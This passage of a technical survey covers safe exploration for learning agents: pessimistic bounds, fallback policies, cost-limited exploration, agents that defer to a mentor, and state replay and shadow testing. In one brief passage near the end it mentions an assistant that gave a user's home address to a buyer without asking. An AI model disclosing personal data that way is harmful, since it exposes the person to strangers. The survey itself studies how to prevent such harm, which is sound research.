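The penalty from conservative Q-learning is designed to be pessimistic, but it failed to provide a valid bound in every run. In the film simulation, Kiyohara and colleagues traced some of its failures to overconfidence about mediocre films in the log, which fits how the penalty raises estimates for logged actions.

DEPSUE did well when the logged policy was poor. When the logged policy was nearly optimal, simply forcing exploration 5 per cent of the time tried more new labels, earned more reward than five rounds of DEPSUE did, and never broke the limit. Forced exploration is guaranteed to stay within the limit because rewards can't be negative and the system follows the logged policy the other 95 per cent of the time.

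DEPSUE requires the logged policy's propensities, a threshold chosen in advance, an upper limit on rewards, and features that describe the new items. Its lower bound also assumes that future users resemble those in the log.

### Falling back on a safe policy

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, limit harm, measured as a cost, separately from reward. Their agent, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy from a simulator or old data and has a cost limit d for each episode. Before each action, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then following the cautious policy. It takes the action if the sum is below d; otherwise, the cautious policy takes over.

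An action's pessimistic future cost is the cost that the agent's model predicts plus an amount for the model's uncertainty. For example, if the limit is 10 and the agent has already incurred a cost of 6, then, ignoring discounting, it can take an action with a pessimistic future cost of 3 but not one with a cost of 5.

SOOPER plans optimistically by practising in its learned model, where it gets a bonus for reaching situations that the model predicts poorly. A practice run ends wherever the cautious policy would take over, and the agent then receives a low estimate of the reward that policy would collect. This encourages it to find safe routes with higher reward. As the model improves, the penalty for uncertainty shrinks and the agent can take actions it previously had to avoid.

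Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode and the average regret per episode tends to zero. They also trained a real remote-controlled car to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five repetitions, the car ended with roughly twice the reward of the cautious policy and stayed within the cost limit throughout.

The proof assumes a lot of prior knowledge. The cautious policy must be safe under every version of the world that the agent considers possible, and the model's stated uncertainty must be reliable. The agent must also know how sharply the car's behaviour, the rewards and the costs can change between similar situations, and how complex the car's dynamics can be. Learning happens in episodes, with a reset after each one. An assistant that sends emails has no such resets, and Wendl and colleagues leave that case to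 future work.

### Limiting the cost of optimistic exploration

*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) presents COX-Q, which doesn't need a safe policy to start from. COX-Q shifts the agent's usual action in the direction where an optimistic estimate of reward rises fastest, and shortens the shift if the estimated cost would exceed the limit. If the limit is 10, the current estimate is 8, and cost rises by 4 per unit of movement, the agent can move at most half a unit. Where the estimated cost is already too high, the agent looks for a direction that doesn't increase cost or reduce reward. COX-Q also adjusts the maximum shift according to recent actual costs.

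In simulated robots with a speed limit, COX-Q kept costs during training near or below the limit, especially in the middle and later stages. A driving simulation compared COX-Q with CAL, which uses cautious cost estimates but no optimistic exploration, and with a version of ORAC, which explores optimistically without limiting costs during training. Each method trained once per scenario for 512,000 steps and then made 2,000 test drives.

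| Scenario | Method | Crashes and road departures in training | Collisions in tests | Timeouts in tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | CAL | 1,544 | 186 | 1 |
| Overtaking | ORAC | 3,215 | 97 | 887 |
| Overtaking | COX-Q | 1,665 | 99 | 0 |
| Intersection | CAL | 739 | 23 | 1 |
| Intersection | ORAC | 3,589 | 18 | 12 |
| Intersection | COX-Q | 1,123 | 12 | 0 |
| T-junction | CAL | 1,675 | 36 | 17 |
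| T-junction | ORAC | 3,837 | 28 | 86 |
| T-junction | COX-Q | 1,794 | 21 | 5 |

COX-Q had at most about half as many training accidents as ORAC, and fewer test collisions than CAL. But CAL had the fewest training accidents in all three scenarios, so optimistic exploration still led to more accidents during training. Each method was trained only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The cost limit was so close to zero that the cars exceeded it throughout training, so the experiment tested how COX-Q chooses a direction when it is over the limit, but not whether it can stay within one.

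More than a thousand accidents per scenario are acceptable only in a simulator. COX-Q needs a cost limit and a cost signal from the start, and its theory assumes that the cost estimates are accurate. In navigation tasks where costs were rare, the agent underestimated them early in training and exceeded the limit. Li and colleagues identify this underestimation, rather than the exploration rule, as the main obstacle in such tasks. To explore within its limit, the agent needs accurate cost estimates for actions it has not taken, but early in training it has little experience to learn them from.

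## Asking a mentor, simulating or replaying instead of trying

A deployed agent can't learn how bad a crash would be by crashing, so it needs other evidence about dangerous actions. It can ask a *mentor*, a person or trusted policy that chooses the action for it. Its operator can try the action in a simulator or in a restored copy of the system. The operator can also run a new policy in *shadow operation*, recording what the policy would do without carrying it out.

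### An agent that asks when it expects to learn

Cohen and colleagues, who proved the destruction theorem about unlimited exploration, also designed Mentee, an agent that leaves all exploration to a mentor. Mentee assigns probabilities to the possible environments and to its mentor's possible policies. At each step it either lets the mentor act or takes the action it expects to bring the most reward.

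The probability of deferring depends on how much Mentee expects to learn. Let V be the amount by which it expects its beliefs to change if the mentor acts for the next m steps. Mentee calculates

min(1, ηV/m)

where η is a constant, and averages this over all lengths m, with less weight on longer ones. It also uses values of V from recent steps, so that it is likely to let the mentor finish what it started.

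Repeated observations of the same thing soon become uninformative. An agent with no idea of an action's success rate expects to gain 0.28 bits of information from the first result, but only about 0.0007 bits from the thousandth. A new kind of situation can make Mentee defer to its mentor more often again, whereas exploration on a 1/t schedule keeps decaying.

Cohen and colleagues prove that two things happen with probability 1:

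- The probability of deferring tends to zero.
- Mentee's expected future reward becomes at least as high as the mentor's would be from the same position.

Mentee starts with finite uncertainty, so its probability of deferring can't keep returning to, say, 1 per cent, because it would then gain an unlimited amount of information. When the mentor has almost nothing left to teach it, Mentee can accurately predict what the mentor's policy would earn. It can also predict what its own policy earns, because it sees the results. Since it follows the policy with the highest predicted reward, it can't go on earning less than the mentor.

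The test of Mentee used a ten-by-ten grid where each cell had a 20 per cent chance of containing a permanent trap. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward on average than either its mentor or three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on 6.7 per cent of steps.

Mentee's estimates can still be wrong for actions that neither it nor the mentor takes. Cohen and colleagues warn that only its exploration is safe, because Mentee could still cause a disaster by taking an action it wrongly considers best.

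*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) addresses this danger with an agent that receives rewards between 0 and 1 but believes that rewards as low as −L are possible. After a long period of high rewards, the agent has little to gain and a lot to lose from trying anything unprecedented. It defers to a mentor whenever its predicted value falls to −1 or below. It also starts deferring at random, with probability t^(−1/3) at step t, and continues for ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps, where γ is the discount factor.

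They prove that the agent's regret compared with its best mentor grows more slowly than time, and that the agent's own policy will not be the first to cause any event with a simple enough description. For example, if "a stranger receives the user's home address" is simple enough and the mentors never cause it, the agent won't either.

The random deferrals become less frequent only slowly. With γ = 0.9, the mentor still makes about 19 per cent of decisions after a million steps, and with γ = 0.99 it makes about 70 per cent. No computer can run the agent exactly. Its low estimates for unprecedented actions come from the −L in its initial beliefs, so they don't show what those actions would have earned.

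### Why some problems require constant questions

Plaut, Zhu and Russell multiply together an agent's chances of avoiding catastrophe at each decision, but assume the agent never observes those chances. It learns only what the mentor would do in the situations it asks about.

To apply a mentor's answer to other situations, the agent needs an assumption called *local generalisation*. Each situation is a point with n numerical features. The assumption is that if the agent in situation x takes the mentor's action from situation x′ instead of the mentor's action for x, the chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most L times the distance between x and x′, where L is a constant.

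Even with this assumption and a perfectly safe mentor, the agent may have to keep asking. Suppose situations are numbers between 0 and 1, L is 1, and the agent makes a million decisions. Divide the range into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a risk averaging 1 in 40,000. The agent can't work out which action is safe in one section from what it knows about the others.

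An agent that asks 1,000 questions has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, so it makes about 450,000 wrong decisions. Its chance of survival is about exp(−450,000/40,000), or 1 in 77,000. Asking 10,000 questions, one in each section, would solve this problem, but with 100,000 sections the same number of questions would give the agent only about a 32 per cent chance of survival. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that for any agent whose rate of asking tends to zero, there are problems where its chance of survival also tends to zero, even though the mentor always survives.

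The agent fails because the mentor's rule can be arbitrarily irregular. If the mentor instead allows every order that scores below some threshold, each answer rules out many possible thresholds. The *VC dimension* of a set of rules is the largest number of situations for which the rules can produce every combination of yes and no answers. It is 1 for threshold rules and 10,000 for arbitrary rules over the 10,000 sections.

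If the VC dimension is finite and the situations are not too concentrated, both the added risk of catastrophe and the rate of asking can tend to zero. The agent learns the mentor's rule from occasional random questions. It also asks whenever a situation is too far from the nearest one in which the mentor took the proposed action. Learning the rule keeps errors rare, and the distance check limits the risk from each error.

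### From survival to reward in three steps

Avoiding catastrophe is not enough for an agent that also has to earn rewards. In their later work on irreversible dynamics, Plaut and colleagues reach a guarantee on reward through three *reductions*, each of which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one:

1. **From constant feedback to occasional questions.** They start with a learner that makes few errors when it hears the right action after every decision. The new agent asks at random and trains the learner only on those answers. If it asks about one decision in 32, the limit on its errors rises by about a factor of 32.
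2. **From few errors to little risk.** The agent follows the learner only if the mentor has taken the same action within a distance ε of the current situation. Otherwise it asks. Each remaining error then adds at most Lε to the risk.
3. **From little risk to high reward.** The algorithm stays the same. The agent can earn less than the mentor by reaching worse states or by acting worse in the states it reaches. Plaut and colleagues prove that the two losses together are at most T + 1 times the total added risk, where T is the number of steps.

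If we ignore logarithms and constants, then with one feature, a million steps and L = 1, the agent asks roughly 31,600 random questions and sets ε to 0.001. Its roughly 32 errors add a total risk of 0.032, so it loses at most about 32,000 units of reward, or 0.032 per step.

With n features, the number of errors grows as T^(1/(2n+2)) and the risk from each one falls as T^(−2/(2n+2)). Multiplying these together and then by T gives regret of order

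T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

so the average regret per step falls as T^(−1/(2n+2)). The share of decisions on which the agent asks falls at the same rate.

| Features | Average regret or share of questions after a million steps, before constants | Steps needed to reach 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 1 million |
| 5 | 0.32 | 10¹² |
| 10 | 0.53 | 10²² |
| 100 | 0.93 | 10²⁰² |

The regret bound also contains a factor of log T, which is 13.8 for a million steps. With ten features and the other constants set to 1, the bound is therefore about 7 per step, although an agent can lose at most 1 per step. The agent may do much better, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with a log of earlier decisions would reduce the number of questions.

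This agent solves the "Heaven or Hell" problem only because the mentor knows which way to go. It also learns what the mentor would do, but not how good the alternatives are.

### Doing better than the mentor

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes an agent that can outperform its mentor. The mentor must never take an action that damages long-term prospects. In every state, it must also take a best long-term action with probability above some ε, but it may choose badly the rest of the time.

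The agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing the environment and the mentor. It picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and follows the best policy under that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether any hypothesis it still considers plausible implies that the mentor would never take that action in that state. If so, it lets the mentor act instead.

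Suppose there are ten safe actions, one of which gives a reward of 1 while the others give 0, and the mentor picks among them at random. An agent that always defers averages 0.1 per step. Kosoy's agent learns that all ten are safe and then learns which one gives the reward, so its average reward approaches 1. The mentor's varied choices replace forced exploration, with ε as the minimum probability that the mentor takes the best action. If the mentor never takes that action, the agent isn't guaranteed to find it.

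Kosoy measures time by the horizon 1/(1 − γ). Regret grows as the 3/4 power of the horizon and the number of deferrals as the 1/4 power, so a horizon of a million steps gives a regret of about 31,600 and about 32 deferrals, ignoring constants. But the constants are large enough that with ten hypotheses, ten actions and ε = 0.1, the regret bound is uninformative until the horizon exceeds about 46 million steps, even if the theorem's unspecified constant is 1. The analysis also requires a finite number of states, so it doesn't cover an assistant that never sees the same email twice.

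### Can the mentor and the comparisons be trusted?

Answering 31,600 questions at one minute each would take a mentor 527 hours, or about 13 working weeks. The ten-feature agent would need about 8,900 hours of the mentor's time for a million decisions. Some decisions also can't wait for an answer.

When no mentor is available, *Learning When Not to Learn* lets the agent abstain in unfamiliar situations. The regret bound still grows exponentially with the number of features. An agent that abstains also gets no evidence of the reward it would have received by acting.

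A mentor also has to be extremely reliable, because small risks add up over a long run and an agent that matches the mentor perfectly does no better than the mentor. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better to avoid applications for which no almost perfectly safe mentor exists. In Kosoy's design, the agent could also treat a single blunder by the mentor as safe and repeat it.

Choosing a safe action is easier than recognising every dangerous one. Cohen and colleagues point out that a mentor may never carry out a dangerous plan only because it is complicated and unfamiliar, yet may miss the danger if the agent proposes it. An assistant that asks its user to approve a proposed action relies on the user to notice the danger, whereas Mentee needs only a mentor whose own choices are safe.

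All these models also assume that the mentor acts only on information the agent has. Otherwise, the mentor's answers have the same hidden confounding as an ordinary log, as with the clerk who phoned buyers before releasing orders.

Local generalisation can fail too. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that without local generalisation, avoiding catastrophe can be impossible even with a learnable mentor. Two emails that differ only by the word "not" may require opposite responses, so the agent's measure of distance has to place them far apart. Plaut and colleagues compare meeting this requirement to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built.

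### Restoring the moment before a decision

The operator of a software agent can sometimes save the state of the agent's tools, return to that state later and try another action. In *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) do this with a language model that answers questions by searching, reading and checking passages. They restore the tools to their state before a decision and run the chosen action, then restore them again and run an alternative. The same fixed version of the model finishes both attempts. An attempt scores 1 if both the answer and the supporting evidence are correct and complete, and 0 otherwise. The difference D between the two scores is a noisy measure of the decision's *credit*, its value compared with the available alternatives.

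They draw the alternative using only what the model knew before the decision. If the alternative depended on the chosen action, a bad decision could look good because it was compared with a worse one.

Replaying every decision would be too expensive, so a second model predicts each decision's credit as d. The system then replays the decision with a known probability q and records the credit as

d + (D − d)/q if it replays the decision, and d otherwise.

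This is augmented inverse propensity weighting, where q is the propensity of a replay and the predictor is fixed before the replays. Raising q here takes only computing time.

A better predictor reduces only the second part of the variance, which is

σ²/q + (1/q − 1)(d − Δ)²

where Δ is the true credit and σ² is the variance of D. With σ² = 0.25, q = 0.1 and a prediction error of 0.1, the outcomes' own randomness contributes 2.5 and the prediction error only 0.09.

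Meng and colleagues tested the estimates at 2,000 decision points in an artificial environment where they could calculate the true credit. The root mean squared error was 0.1160 for the predictor alone and 0.0666 with selective replay. Replaying all decisions with equal probability did slightly better, at 0.0649. But selective replay, which focuses on the decisions that matter most for training, reduced the error in the training signal by 7 per cent. So an operator who mainly wants accurate estimates may do better with equal probabilities.

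After full training, the model answered correctly with complete evidence on 56.71 per cent of questions in one benchmark and 36.82 per cent in another. A method with the same access to replays but no correction for selection scored 4.19 and 3.86 percentage points lower. But after a single training update from identical data, the differences were only 0.12 and 0.36 points, too small to distinguish from chance. When Meng and colleagues corrupted a fifth of the labels used to judge attempts, the model's score on the second benchmark fell to 30.21 per cent.

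#### Is the copy faithful?

The comparison is valid only if the restored system behaves like the original. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) formalizes this for software agents by requiring that any fixed sequence of h actions have the same distribution of results from the restored state as from the original. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) proposes measuring how often restored and reference runs agree under a fixed test policy and reporting the result as a "replay certificate".

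The copy has to include the agent's environment as well as the conversation. If an assistant has already submitted a form, restoring only its messages leaves the form submitted. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context together with the environment under its control, and reuses the model's earlier replies from the log so that they don't change. *Planarian* (2026) also saves and restores remote parts of an agent's environment.

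Even a perfect copy gives only one random outcome per run. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) therefore calls for repeated runs and stated controls. If two actions succeed 50 and 40 per cent of the time, estimating the difference with a standard error of 5 percentage points takes about 200 independent runs of each action.

### Learning to predict the result

An operator with enough replayed outcomes can train a model to predict the results of new actions instead of trying them. *Software World Models* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does this for code changes. A change can pass every test in its own project but break other programs that depend on that project.

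One system restores a software state and runs several candidate changes from it, including risky and subtly wrong ones. This exploration does no lasting harm because the software can be reset. A language model then learns from the results to predict which programs a new change will break.

Accuracy was measured with the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted failures that occur with the share of actual failures that the model predicts. On unseen artificial systems, the model averaged 0.571, compared with 0.431 for a method that follows recorded dependencies. With 100 training records, choosing informative changes gave 0.529, compared with 0.399 for choosing changes at random.

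The training also helped a coding agent protect other programs before making a change. The average number of broken programs per task fell from 0.600 to 0.363 on artificial systems and from 0.387 to 0.309 on real software libraries. On the real libraries, though, the trained agent identified only half of the programs that a change would affect. For failures caused by unrecorded dependencies in these libraries, the F1 score was only 0.198, compared with 0.137 for the method based on recorded dependencies.

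Su and colleagues also derive a rule for when to act on a prediction. In their tasks, protecting a program costs 0.05 and leaving it broken costs 0.25, so protection is worthwhile if the chance of failure is above 20 per cent. At exactly 20 per cent, a real check is worthwhile if it costs less than 0.04. The rule needs calibrated probabilities, because an agent that underestimates the risk will skip useful checks. With low-cost checks, checking every program could work better than relying on the model.

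A simulator trained on ordinary logs, without replays, would still have to guess about actions that the logs don't contain.

### Shadow operation

In shadow operation, the current policy makes every real decision, while the system logs what a new policy would choose given the same information. Suppose a company tests a new payment filter this way. If the old filter allows an order that the new one would block, the company later learns whether blocking it would have prevented a fraud or lost a sale. But the company doesn't see what would have happened to orders that the old filter blocks and the new one would allow.

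Suppose 10,000 of a million payments are these blocked orders. Each would earn between −$100 and $3, so allowing them all could lose up to $1 million or gain up to $30,000. Shadow operation can't narrow this range, but it identifies the orders that matter. Releasing 1,000 of them at random would let us estimate their average value with a standard error of about 32 cents if the fraud rate is 1 per cent.

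Shadow operation is less informative for an assistant whose actions affect what happens next. After the first disagreement, the new policy is tested only on situations that the old policy's actions created. If the two policies agree at each step with 95 per cent probability, 64 per cent of 20-step tasks contain at least one disagreement. In those tasks, the log doesn't show how the new policy would have handled the consequences of its own choice.

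### People and services outside the copy

An operator could restore the assistant that sold Matt Robb's keyboard to its state just before it gave out his address, and have it ask Robb first, but couldn't return Robb or the buyer to that moment. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) describes a system that saves a conversation just before the user replies, then continues it with different replies. The tools start from the same state each time, but the replies come from a simulated user, so they may differ from what a real person would write.

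Meng and colleagues note that live services and irreversible actions need isolation or a reproducible emulator. A copy of an assistant's email account can show that a message went out, but not whether the recipient forwarded it. For work in physical settings, the branches in *Testing Agentic Service Systems* normally start from a digital representation of what researchers observed, which leaves out anything they didn't record.

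A mentor acts in the real world, so the reactions to its choices are real, though fraudsters may respond differently to a filter that allows every order from a new shop. Fraudsters can't react to a shadow policy, because it releases no orders. To learn how they would respond to that filter, the company would have to run it somewhere, perhaps in one country for a month, and accept the losses if they exploit it.
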